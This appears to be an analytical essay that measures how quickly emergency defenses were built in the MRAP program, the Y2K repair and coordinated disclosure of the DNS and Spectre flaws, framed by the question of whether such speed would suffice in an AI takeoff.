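# How Fast Societies Build Defenses in an Emergency, and Whether That Would Be Fast Enough in an AI Takeoff

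## What counts as an emergency mobilization, and how is its speed measured?

A defense helps only if it is in place before the threat does its damage. Governments and companies usually take years to introduce a new protective measure, as they argue about the need, find the money, test a design and start production in small numbers. In emergencies they have sometimes moved much faster. American car plants switched to military production in the Second World War, programmers around the world repaired date-handling software before 1 January 2000, and in 2020 regulators authorized COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Other crash efforts produced a working defense only after the danger had changed or passed.

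Artificial intelligence has recently given people a practical reason to ask how fast they can build a defense once they are frightened. An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it, and forecasts of its length range from days to decades. The length matters because a society that needs three years to field a new protection could do so within a ten-year takeoff but not within a six-month one.

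An emergency mobilization is an effort to put a protective measure in place much faster than normal because leaders or the public believe a serious threat is near. This definition is broader than the official American one. The Pentagon's 2023 industrial strategy, quoted in *Mobilizing the Defense Industrial Base in the Event of Major Conflict* (McGinn and Cassidy, 2024), defines mobilization as the legal and regulatory mechanisms that let the government rapidly expand and draw on the defense industry in war or national emergency. That does not obviously cover a software patch or a lockdown, though both protect people and have happened at emergency speed.

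### Three clocks

The time a mobilization takes can be divided into three intervals. Recognition time runs from the first credible warning to the decision to act at scale. Build time runs from that decision to the first working deployment. Coverage time runs from that deployment until most of the people or systems at risk are protected.

The division is useful because the three intervals involve different work. Recognition time is spent on persuasion and moving a request through offices, build time on design, testing and tooling, and coverage time on mass production, transport and installation. A faster factory therefore doesn't shorten recognition time. The division also explains why honest people give very different answers about how long an effort took, since its admirers tend to start counting at the decision and its critics at the first warning.

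The measured speed of the American program to buy mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq depends on when the clock starts. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni (2010), in *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, call it the largest and fastest industrial mobilization since the Second World War, but they also describe a delay of nearly two years before it began.

### From the Marines' request to Gates's order

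An MRAP is an armored truck with high ground clearance and a V-shaped hull, which deflects the blast of a mine away from the crew. American troops in Iraq mostly drove the Humvee, a much lighter vehicle with a flat bottom. According to Gansler and colleagues, monthly attacks with improvised bombs rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 600 in June 2004, and to more than 2,000 by June 2006.

On 17 February 2005 the deputy commander of a Marine force in Iraq signed an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) traces what happened to it. The Marines' purchasing command had seen a draft the previous November, identified nine possible suppliers, and planned to begin fielding vehicles by March 2006. But in June 2005 the Marine commandant decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a more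 heavily armored Humvee that was already in production. The office responsible for the MRAP request assumed this decision met the request and stopped work in August. The commandant told the auditors that he never meant the Humvee decision to stop the MRAP request. Nobody rejected the request, and it stayed in a tracking system until an information technology specialist closed the entry on 7 November 2006.

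The headquarters for western Iraq sent a new request for 185 vehicles in May 2006 and another for 1,000 in July, both through a channel that serves all the armed services. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Procurement and Delivery of Joint Service Armor Protected Vehicles* (2009) gives the dates of the next steps. US Central Command approved both requests on 26 October 2006. The Marines signed a contract on 9 November with Force Protection Industries, the only firm they judged able to deliver quickly enough, and contracts with nine firms on 25 January 2007. The first ten vehicles arrived in February.

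On 2 May 2007, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates made the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicle the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase. The memorandum, which McGinn and Cassidy reproduce in part, includes the line "Speed is of essence." As a result, Gates approved a rating that obliged suppliers to fill MRAP orders ahead of others, the Army waived a restriction on foreign armor steel, and the Pentagon paid to expand steel and tire production, according to *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The government accepted 64 vehicles in May 2007, 1,189 in December, and 3,479 over the whole year. By July 2009, manufacturers had produced 16,204 and the services had fielded 13,848 in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to a later GAO testimony, *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan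 2009).

### Which clock took longest

If the Marine request was the first credible warning and Gates's order was the decision to act at scale, recognition took 26 months. Building took another five, if the first working deployment is dated to October 2007, when the program reached initial operational capability.

Coverage is harder to date because nobody recorded when most troops at risk had an MRAP to ride in. A reasonable substitute is the date when half of the 15,838 vehicles approved in 2008 had reached the war zones. GAO put the number in the field at about 6,600 in mid-2008, and the Department of Defense Inspector General counted 12,073 shipped by that November. Half had therefore arrived roughly eight to thirteen months after initial operational capability. By these figures, recognition took longer than building and coverage combined.

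Factories were already delivering vehicles when Gates gave his order, so the decision could instead be dated to Central Command's approval in October 2006. That would shorten recognition to 20 months and lengthen build time to about 12, but recognition would still be the longest of the three stages. The approval also covered only 1,185 vehicles, about a thirteenth of the eventual fleet, so it was hardly a decision to act at the scale that turned out to be needed.

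The choice of starting point makes more difference. Gansler and colleagues note that the wait for an approved requirement was 20 months from the 2005 request but only five months from the first request of 2006. A critic could also count from June 1994, when an Army report on the intervention in Somalia described the Humvee, even with a mine-protection kit, as a death trap if it hit an antitank mine, and recommended mine-resistant vehicles.

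| Count from | Count to | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Army report on Somalia, June 1994 | Gates's order, 2 May 2007 | nearly 13 years |
| Marine request, 17 February 2005 | Initial operational capability, October 2007 | about 33 months |
| Marine request, 17 February 2005 | First contract, 9 November 2006 | 21 months |
| First joint request, 21 May 2006 | Approval, 26 October 2006 | 5 months |
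| First contract, 9 November 2006 | First vehicles, February 2007 | 3 months |
| Gates's order, 2 May 2007 | 1,189 vehicles in one month, December 2007 | under 8 months |

Every row is correct. Even 33 months was quick by Pentagon standards. Sullivan cites a 2006 reform panel that proposed a six-year limit for weapons programs to reach the same milestone.

It is disputed whether the 2005 request was a credible warning. The officer who signed it later told the auditors that the armored Humvee was adequate for the threat at the time and that the MRAPs could have come within two to five years. Most attacks on vehicles then came from the side. Insurgents shifted toward mines under the vehicle in the summer of 2006, in response to the better-armored Humvees. On this account, the warning became urgent only in 2006, and the recognition time was much shorter than critics say. The Department of Defense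 Inspector General did not accept this account. The request was marked urgent and top priority, and mines had caused 70 percent of American vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60 percent in Somalia. The auditors seem right that the request deserved a decision, but it is much less clear that anyone in 2005 should have foreseen a need for more than fifteen thousand vehicles.

The size of the request, a thousand vehicles or more, probably mattered too. In December 2003 the same Marine force had asked for only 27 similar vehicles for its engineers, and the first of them deployed ten months later. Gansler and colleagues suggest several likely reasons for the reluctance, none of which concerned how to build an MRAP. Commanders expected to withdraw troops soon, planners wanted lighter forces that could move quickly, and a costly new truck threatened the budgets of vehicles already in development.

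### Why the build was short

The MRAP program took five months to go from Gates's order to a usable fleet, but it had a head start, meaning research, plans, plants or orders that existed before the decision to mobilize. Rhodesia and South Africa had developed mine-resistant vehicles decades earlier, and American bomb-disposal and route-clearing units had used a few in Iraq since 2003. By the end of April 2007 the government had also accepted 77 vehicles under earlier contracts. Sullivan considers the reliance on existing technology the biggest difference between the MRAP and ordinary Pentagon programs. A comparison of build times can be badly misleading if one mobilization had a head start and the other did not.

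Latent capacity, meaning people, factories or networks built for other purposes that can turn to defense, also helped. Of the five firms that received most of the orders, four had long experience making military or commercial vehicles in volume. Navistar, a truck maker, received the largest share, at 5,214 vehicles.

At-risk investment is money spent on production before anyone knows that the product works. The Pentagon ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. Some manufacturers also took a risk by buying steel and other parts before they had orders. GAO reports that more than 100 vehicles from two suppliers failed early tests and never went to the troops as MRAPs. That was a small loss compared with the months saved and a fleet of over 15,000. However, testing also exposed reliability, handling and safety faults in vehicles from every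 supplier, and some of these faults had to be fixed after production.

Production figures alone would make MRAP coverage look much better than it was. Each vehicle left the factory without radios, jammers and other mission equipment, and nearly all went to a government site in Charleston, South Carolina, to have it installed. The first ten waited there for an average of almost 14 days and then spent another 14 in the workshop. A year later the whole process took less than ten days, including under two for installation. Transport and handover added more time, which helps explain why manufacturers had delivered 9,121 vehicles by May 2008 but only about 6,600 were in the field.

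### A target that moves

Insurgents are an adaptive threat, meaning that they change their behavior in response to the defense. When the Pentagon added armor to Humvees, insurgents built larger bombs and turned to explosively formed penetrators, charges that can punch through heavy armor. By December 2007, the Pentagon was already buying test models of a tougher successor to the MRAP, though most of the first MRAPs had yet to arrive. Deliveries passed the Marines' original request of 1,169 vehicles in October 2007, but by then the approved requirement had grown to 15,374. Against an adaptive threat, coverage can fall even while production is rising.

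MRAPs seem to have protected the people inside them. *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Feickert, 2009) gives Pentagon figures from May 2008 showing a casualty rate of 6 percent in MRAPs and 22 percent in armored Humvees. This was not a controlled comparison, and the two vehicles may have done different jobs on different roads, but the gap is large and fits what one would expect from the hull design.

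It is harder to say whether the MRAPs came in time. Senators Joe Biden and Kit Bond told Gates in the summer of 2007 that delay since February 2005 had led to between 621 and 742 deaths. Both senators were pressing for faster delivery, and even the Marines' own plan would have put no vehicles in the field before about March 2006. Gansler and colleagues report that some analysts think the MRAP arrived too late to make much difference, because bomb casualties were already falling as the fleet grew. A new counterinsurgency strategy, successes on the ground and better methods of finding bombs all contributed to that fall, and it is difficult to separate their effects from the vehicle's. By 2009, according to Feickert, the Army and Marines expected to put almost 8,000 of their nearly 16,000 MRAPs into storage.

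Two related purchases went faster. In May 2006, the same month as the first joint request for vehicles for American troops, the US military signed a contract for a similar vehicle for the Iraqi army. Deliveries to Iraq began 90 days later, helped by a small order, an existing design and production lines that were already running. In 2009 the Pentagon bought a lighter MRAP for Afghanistan's bad roads. Oshkosh, the manufacturer, won the contract on 30 June, began deliveries in October and reached 1,000 vehicles a month in December. The original program took eleven months after awarding its nine contracts to reach a similar rate. But officials had begun to look at a lighter vehicle in the summer of 2008, so it again took longer to get to a contract than to go from the contract to full production.

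## How was the Y2K repair finished by a date that could not move?

The programmers who repaired the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, knew exactly when the danger would arrive, and the fault did not change in response to their work. The MRAP program, by contrast, had no deadline and faced an enemy who kept building bigger bombs.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, traces the fault to programmers' decades-long practice of recording years with two digits, such as 97 for 1997, to save money on storage. In that format 2000 looks the same as 1900, so a program that calculates, compares or sorts by date can go wrong. For example, a pension program might calculate a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1935, it would get 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999 but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. It might then reject the claim, pay the wrong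 amount or stop running.

### Widening and windowing

One repair was to widen the year in each date to four digits. The pension program then correctly computes 2000 − 1935 = 65, and the repair will last for centuries. But a record that held a birth date as 350412 now holds 19350412, so everything after it moves two places, and programmers must also change every other program that reads the record. Any program they miss will be incompatible with the new format. At the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site, software that tracked nuclear material began naming its files with four-digit years while the program that transferred them still expected two digits. The transfer failed, and staff moved the data on magnetic tape, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

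The cheaper repair, "windowing", leaves the stored data alone and adds a rule for reading it. With a pivot year of 30, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It reads the pensioner's dates as 2000 and 1935 and again gets 65. But it reads a birth year of 1925 as 2025 and computes an age of −25. The rule also fails in 2030, which the program would read as 1930. And a second system with a pivot of 50 would read 40 as 2040, while the first reads it as 1940. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) warned of trouble both at the pivot year and between systems with different pivots. It also found that most fixes outside the United States used a cruder method, turning back the computer's clock, which postponed the permanent repair.

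### Finding, ranking and testing the systems

Neither repair was difficult in a single program. The difficulty was that a large agency had thousands of programs, many of them 20 to 25 years old, badly documented and written in obsolete languages. For some, nobody could find the source code. GAO's guide divided the work into five phases:

- awareness, in which managers accept the problem and appoint someone to run the repair;
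- assessment, in which staff list every system and decide which to fix first;
- renovation, in which programmers convert, replace or retire systems;
- validation, in which they test the results;
- implementation, in which the repaired systems go into daily use.

Assessment was slow because, as the government's Y2K chief later said, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its own computer systems. Once an agency had a list, it sorted the systems by what would happen if they failed. It had to convert or replace "mission-critical" systems, was supposed to convert those that supported important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest agencies had finished assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70 percent of the expected federal cost.

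GAO wanted renovation done by the middle of 1998, leaving about a year and a half for testing and installation. In IBM's sequence, which GAO's guide gives as an example, programmers test one module, then related modules together, then the complete system, and finally the system with live data. Where several organizations shared a task, each could pass its own tests and still send dates that the next could not read. A food stamp payment, for instance, depends on federal, state and bank computers. In March 1999 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversaw the federal repair, therefore named 42 "high-impact" programs, later 43, and told a lead agency for each to test the whole chain. By mid-December, 30 of the 43 had passed.

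### The timeline

Federal officials set up a working group on Y2K in late 1995. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing in April 1996, and that year Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge. Clinton did so on 4 February 1998, with an order that created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which John Koskinen chaired. If we count the working group as the first credible warning and the order as the decision to act at scale, recognition took a little over two years, about as long as it did for the MRAP.

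Both dates are debatable, because programmers had known about the two-digit year problem for much longer and agencies had begun repairs well before Clinton's order. OMB had required quarterly progress reports since May 1997. Most of the figures below come from *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen 1999), testimony by the GAO director who followed the repair. The last figure is from OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999).

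| Report | Mission-critical federal systems reported ready | Events around that date |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | First quarterly agency reports |
| August 1997 | 19% | Half of large agencies finish assessment |
| November 1997 | 27% | |
| February 1998 | 35% | President's Council created |
| May 1998 | 40% | |
| August 1998 | 50% | |
| November 1998 | 61% | Emergency funds and disclosure law passed in October |
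| February 1999 | 79% | |
| May 1999 | 93% | Target of March 1999 for all systems missed |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | |

Build time is hard to separate from coverage time in the Y2K repair, because each repaired system was itself a small deployment. Repairs covered half of the mission-critical systems six months after Clinton's order and nearly all of them after 22 months.

Progress in the middle of the table looked too slow at the time. In March 1998 GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) concluded that agencies would not fix all their critical systems in time at their current pace. That June, according to Nextgov's *GAO says agency systems headed for Y2K breakdown* (1998), Willemssen estimated that they would have to quadruple their rate of work. The share of systems ready had risen by five points in the previous quarter, a rate that would have brought it to roughly 72 percent by 1 January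 2000. Agency officials answered that many systems were nearly finished and would soon count as ready. They were largely right, and the share rose by 10, 11 and then 18 points over the next three quarters. Agencies did speed up, but the measure also gave no credit for half-repaired systems, which made progress look slow at first and sudden later.

There are better reasons to doubt the percentages. The White House counted 8,589 mission-critical systems in late 1997, and OMB counted 6,175 two years later. Agencies had planned to retire only 381, so most of the reduction probably came from merging systems or reclassifying them as less critical. The smaller count matters less because agencies had also finished more than 97 percent of their other systems by December 1999. Some of the reports were also wrong. At the end of 1998, the agency that ran Medicare listed 54 systems operated by outside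 contractors as ready, but an independent reviewer found that none of them was. Critics could fairly say that the public didn't know how ready the government was until the rollover.

OMB had allowed time for such errors. In late 1997 it moved the deadline for putting repaired systems into use from November 1999 to March 1999. Agencies missed the new deadline, with 92 percent of systems ready according to GAO (1999), but they still had nine months left. On 14 December 1999 OMB reported that eight mission-critical systems, mostly administrative, were still unfinished.

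### What drove the pace

The obvious explanation is the deadline, which no official could postpone. In comments on GAO's 2000 report, OMB called Y2K a finite problem with a fixed deadline and therefore much simpler than computer security, where the technical threat changes quickly. Programmers could also test their Y2K repairs by setting a test computer's clock forward, which they can't do for repairs against attackers. The deadline also helped managers refuse other work. In *Statement of Jacob J. Lew* (1999), OMB's director testified that by June 1999 agencies were delaying other computer projects and avoiding unrelated system changes.

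Everyone knew the date in 1996 and 1997, when the work was going slowly, so the deadline alone seems not to have been enough. The repair also seems to have needed people who could embarrass or pay those responsible for it. A House subcommittee began issuing report cards for each agency in 1996, and the Energy Department later said that they got the attention of its senior managers. OMB sorted agencies into three tiers and made the two weaker tiers report every month. Top officials mattered as well. In January 1998, the Federal Aviation Administration had no central Y2K program, no full inventory and no schedule. It then set up a strong program office, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent.

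Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, of which $1.1 billion was for defense. OMB reviewed each agency's request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. The Treasury said that it could not have finished some critical systems without these funds. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem criticized OMB for releasing half of the civilian share within two months, when Congress meant it to last three years, and doubted that OMB had examined the requests closely enough. The biggest quarterly gain in the table came just after the money arrived, but agencies had also been due to finish renovation that September, so many systems would have finished testing that winter even without the money.

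The government needed people as well as money. It let agencies rehire retired staff without cutting their pay or pensions and offer bonuses to programmers who might leave. Software companies developed tools that found and corrected some of the faulty code automatically, and OMB credited them with removing the fear of a technician shortage. The government could hire or buy this latent capacity within months.

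*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, argued that most private companies would repair their systems out of self-interest, because they would lose customers if the systems failed. Companies might still spend too little from society's point of view, since a telephone company's failure would hurt many people besides its owners. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded public companies that its anti-fraud rules covered Y2K disclosures, and it took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness. In March 1998, however, companies were still telling investors very little, and some left Y2K out, saying it posed no material threat to them.

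Fear of legal trouble kept companies from helping each other. According to GAO, firms worried that customers would sue over anything they said about whether a product was ready, and that cooperating with competitors might break antitrust law. In July 1998 the Justice Department stated that sharing Y2K information did not by itself raise an antitrust issue. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K, became law on 19 October. This was late, with just over 14 months left before the deadline. Several large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional meetings on the faults they had found and how to test for them. The evidence that the law prompted this cooperation comes mostly from its supporters, but the law did address an obstacle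 that firms had complained about.

### What the repair cost

OMB's final federal estimate was $8.38 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2000. It added up the agencies' own figures for finding and fixing faults, testing, contingency plans and outreach. It left out upgrades that agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of repairs to state systems. The first estimate, in February 1997, had been $2.3 billion. Lew explained that officials had at first thought mainly of large central computers, then found the problem in desktop machines, telephone equipment and embedded chips, the small processors inside devices such as elevators and medical monitors. As late as 1999, the White House raised the estimate from $6.75 billion to $8.05 billion in a single quarter.

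Brown and Campbell put the cost of Y2K to the whole United States at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. They called the total difficult to estimate and relied on several conservative estimates. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) noted that the figure covers 1995 to 2001 and includes an allowance for breakdowns after the rollover. Research firms gave higher estimates, with International Data Corporation putting American spending at $134 billion and the Gartner Group at $150 billion to $225 billion.

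Estimates of the worldwide cost are even rougher. International Data Corporation estimated $320 billion. The Senate committee also cites $500 billion, which it attributes to a Newsweek journalist without giving a method. Many organizations had estimated their own costs at about a dollar per line of code, so a company with ten million lines would have budgeted about $10 million whether or not it found much to fix. The committee thought the true worldwide cost might never be known.

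Some of this money paid for more than date repairs. The Postal Service, for example, completely renovated its information systems. The work also created risks that the spending totals don't include. Companies and agencies suddenly gave outside contractors access to sensitive systems, and GAO criticized the Federal Aviation Administration for letting foreign nationals work on software critical to air safety. Some repairs also introduced new faults. In Manatee County, Florida, Y2K fixes delayed correct utility bills to 20,000 customers by a month.

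### Was the money wasted?

Very little went badly wrong on 1 January 2000. The most serious American failure was probably at a ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites. The station stopped working shortly after midnight Greenwich time and did not fully recover until 3 January. Other failures delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day and shut down 800 slot machines in Delaware. Some forecasts had been far worse. Nick Gogerty, an analyst at the London firm International Monitoring, had expected $1.1 trillion in damage worldwide and about $115 billion in the United States, according to Computerworld. The damage may have been so much smaller because the repairs worked or because the forecast was wrong.

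Skeptics have stronger evidence in Italy, Spain and Russia, which spent less per person than the United States and also got through the rollover without serious disruption. If the repair had been essential, one would expect the countries that neglected it to have suffered. The Senate committee admitted that it found the mild outcome abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered four explanations.

The first explanation was that foreign governments and companies may have depended on computers less than Americans had assumed. The committee conceded that outsiders knew little about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone networks. A country with fewer vulnerable systems needs fewer repairs, so the countries that spent little may have spent about the right amount.

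The committee's next explanation was that late starters did more in the last two months of 1999 than observers realized. At a United Nations meeting in December 1998, Koskinen thought that probably half of the delegates from about 120 countries weren't sure why they had come. By June 1999, when more than 170 countries sent delegates, nearly all had a serious national effort under way. They could use American diagnostic software and learn from other countries' mistakes, which made each repair cheaper. Many also set their computer clocks back. The committee added that multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites and pressed host countries to prepare. Countries that had started too late for repairs, it said, had put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation.

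These explanations are plausible, but the committee was not a neutral judge, because it had spent almost two years urging people to act. It also gave no measurement of how much each factor contributed. Some of the explanations support the skeptics' argument. If turning back a clock or keeping paper records was enough in one country, it might have been enough for some American systems that were fully repaired.

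The comparison between countries is evidence against the most alarming view, that any society spending less than the American rate would collapse. But we cannot infer from it what would have happened to the United States without repairs, because the countries differed in how much they relied on computers and how tightly their systems were linked. A country's spending also doesn't measure how well it was protected, because when a software company corrected a product at home, its customers abroad could install the correction without paying for the original work. Reports of failures are unreliable too, since nobody had much reason to publicize a failure. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries officially reported no incidents, although news services had found many in those countries.

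Comparing users of the same system who did and did not make the repair is more informative, and it shows that the fault was real and that the repairs prevented failures. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and an official traced most of them to doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their software. Shops that had not installed a free update to their card-payment software charged customers twice. In Kazakhstan, elevators and air conditioning failed in government buildings that had missed a supplier's upgrade.

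These examples also suggest that many organizations could have waited for a failure and fixed it then. That would have been sensible for a small business with one faulty billing program. Waiting would have been much riskier if everyone had done it, because thousands of organizations would have needed the same programmers in the same week. Some repairs took more than a few days even in the calm after the rollover. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until 19 January.

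The $100 billion was probably not wasted overall, but some of it went toward dangers that turned out to be tiny. The clearest case is embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Later analysis of test results put the rate at 0.001 percent, but that correction came only in the last quarter of 1999, after organizations had spent most of the money.

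## How fast can software makers fix a shared flaw before attackers use it?

Programmers could discuss the Y2K fault openly because its date was fixed, but discussing a security flaw can bring the danger forward by months. Attackers read the announcements too, and when an announcement is vague, they can often work out what was repaired by comparing the old software with the new version. Once a software maker releases a fix, its customers need to install it before attackers, who now have some idea where to look, can exploit the flaw.

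Fixing a flaw before attackers use it is harder when many companies' products share it. If one company releases its fix in May and another isn't ready until July, the first release exposes the second company's customers for two months.

### Coordinated disclosure and the embargo

Software makers try to avoid this through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the makers of vulnerable products about a flaw privately so that fixes are ready when it becomes public. Those told of the flaw keep it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT), a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed warnings between researchers and software makers for three decades. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018), given to a Senate committee on CERT's behalf, describes the process. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the maker or to a coordinator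 such as CERT. The recipients check that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. They write and test a fix while planning the announcement, then publish the flaw and the fix together.

An embargo gives programmers time to build a fix before most attackers know about the flaw. But people who haven't been told can't protect themselves until the embargo ends, and an attacker who has found the flaw independently can use it in the meantime.

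Manion called disclosure between one researcher and one company "largely a solved problem" but considered it unsolved when it involves many companies. Sometimes every company has to write its own fix, and sometimes one company writes it but others have to build it into their products before their customers are safe. The companies also work at different speeds, so some have to hold back a finished fix while others catch up.

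### The DNS repair of 2008

The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a way to make DNS servers store false addresses. An attacker could use it to send people who typed their bank's name to a copy of the bank's website, or to intercept their email. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected products from many makers.

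According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, whose organization supported the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in about 20 seconds, and Kaminsky answered his objections in another 20. Vixie then asked him never to repeat it over an unsecured cell phone.

According to *Responsible Disclosure*, a CERT study of the case (Faber, 2008), CERT heard of the flaw on 19 March, and on 31 March engineers from the US government and the major makers of DNS products met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Kaminsky later said some of them had boarded their flights without knowing what the flaw was. The group chose a stopgap that was fairly easy to install and hid the exact nature of the problem. They also agreed to all release it on the same day, 8 July, because attackers study patches.

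The stopgap made it much harder to get a server to accept a false answer. Before the stopgap, a server accepted an answer if it matched a random number with 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) possible values. The patched server also chose a second number at random, from roughly 16,384 (2<sup>14</sup>) values, which brought the total to about 1.07 billion (2<sup>30</sup>) combinations.

After the meeting, CERT contacted about 150 makers. Its first message asked only which of them had written their own DNS software. A second message explained the flaw and the timetable. The flaw stayed secret, and the makers released their patches on 8 July, 14 weeks after the meeting. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, until he could explain the flaw at a conference in early August.

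The makers' customers got only 13 of those days before the details leaked. On 21 July, after another researcher had published a guess about the flaw, a security company posted a full explanation on its website. The company took it down, but copies had already spread. Public attack tools appeared on 23 July, and on 30 July CERT confirmed that attackers had used the flaw against real sites.

Faber also measured how many machines were still vulnerable, by watching DNS traffic from home users' computers and from a group of servers.

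| Time since the patch | Home users still vulnerable | Servers still vulnerable | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, 8 July | 70% | 62% | |
| First weekend | 47% | | |
| 1 week | | about 52% | |
| 2 weeks | little further change | about 44% | Leak on day 13, attack tools on day 15 |
| 3 weeks | | about 36% | First confirmed attacks on day 22 |
| 1 month | 20–25% | 25% | Patching has mostly stopped |

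The server figures for the first three weeks are calculated from Faber's rates of improvement, about 10 points in the first week and 8 points a week after that. On these figures, a little over a third of the servers were still vulnerable when the attacks began.

By the measures used for the MRAP, this was a very fast mobilization. Recognition took at most two months, if Kaminsky found the flaw in February, and the build took 14 weeks. Most home computers were safe by the first weekend, and most servers were safe during the second week. In both groups, about a third of the machines were already safe when the patch came out, presumably because their software already chose its numbers in the safer way. Home computers probably improved quickly at first because many install updates automatically.

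Administrators had good reason to patch servers more slowly. Every organization that uses the internet depends on DNS, so administrators hesitate to change it without knowing the benefit, and this patch didn't work properly with some corporate firewalls. Secrecy about the flaw made their decision harder. Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, respected security researchers, publicly doubted that the flaw was serious, and Dai Zovi noted how well the announcement promoted Kaminsky's conference talk. Both changed their minds after Kaminsky explained the details by phone, but he could not do this for every administrator. Halvar Flake, who published a guess about the flaw just before the details leaked, argued that public speculation would help people understand the danger.

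Faber concluded that the process had worked. He thought that the long private period added very little risk, that a 30-day gap between releasing the patch and explaining the flaw would have been enough, and that the leak caused attacks before patching was complete. The dates support him on the leak. But 30 days would have been enough only for people who were going to install the patch at all, because between a fifth and a quarter of machines were still vulnerable when patching leveled off. Similarly, Kaminsky's figures from early August, reported by MIT Technology Review, show that 70 percent of Fortune 500 companies had patched their systems and another 15 percent were working on it, but 30 to 40 percent of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable.

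### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in processors, the chips that run a computer's programs. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. Researchers found that this could let one program read data that another has in memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The danger was greatest in cloud computing, where unrelated customers share the same machines.

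The researchers reported the flaws in June 2017. Intel, AMD and Arm, which compete in designing processors, worked together on the response under an embargo that lasted about six months. Manion testified that information about the flaws began to appear in public in November. Full disclosure came on 3 January 2018, about a week earlier than planned.

Many organizations that had to respond learned about the flaws from the news. The companies had not brought in CERT, whose job is to coordinate such cases. Manion thought they should have told the US government sooner, and perhaps other governments, so that the people who protect power grids and other critical systems could prepare. The companies said they stayed silent because the news might leak and because it was hard to be fair, since a government can be both a customer and a regulator, and telling one government but not another is hard to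 justify. The usual advance notice would not have helped much either. Microsoft runs a program that tells qualified governments about flaws five days before their planned release, but Spectre and Meltdown became public six days early.

Some of the fixes were faulty even after six months of preparation. Intel's update made some computers unstable, and one of Microsoft's stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting. An early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read the most protected part of memory and take complete control of the computer, which was arguably worse than the original problem. The working updates also slowed computers, which home users might not notice but operators of busy servers did. Manion blamed the complexity of the hardware and, in some cases, the lack of warning.

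He therefore said that individual users might gain little from installing the updates and that operators of industrial control systems should not install them without significant testing, advice that would have sounded strange in 2008. Fully fixing most of these flaws required a newly designed processor, so full protection depended on how quickly people replaced their computers.

Even so, Manion judged the effort "reasonably successful". Large cloud and software companies updated their own systems and protected many users at once. Competitors had cooperated, and he thought the flaws probably received more attention than the real risk warranted. As with the MRAP, a critic could date recognition of the problem much earlier, since researchers had discussed these security issues in 1995.

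### Why a wider circle needs a shorter embargo

If too few people were told about Spectre before it became public, the obvious remedy is to tell more people. Manion recommended this but warned that a secret can't be kept as long when more people know it.

The risk of a leak grows with both the number of organizations and the length of the embargo. Suppose that each of *n* organizations has a small, independent chance *p* of leaking the secret in any month. The chance that it survives *t* months is then

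(1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>.

If we assume an invented *p* of 0.1 percent, ten organizations have a 94 percent chance of keeping a secret for six months, while 150 organizations have a 41 percent chance. The larger group would have to finish in about 12 days to have the same 94 percent chance. These numbers are only an illustration, because real leaks are not independent and the formula ignores outsiders who find the flaw themselves.

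Telling more companies about a flaw before it is announced also brings in companies that work at different speeds. The company that finishes first usually wants to publish its fix at once, because its customers stay exposed until it does, but publishing endangers the slower companies' customers. Coordinators sometimes wait until shortly before the announcement to tell a company that has a strict policy of publishing early. This preserves the time the other companies need, but it leaves that company less time to write its own fix, which is unfair to its customers.

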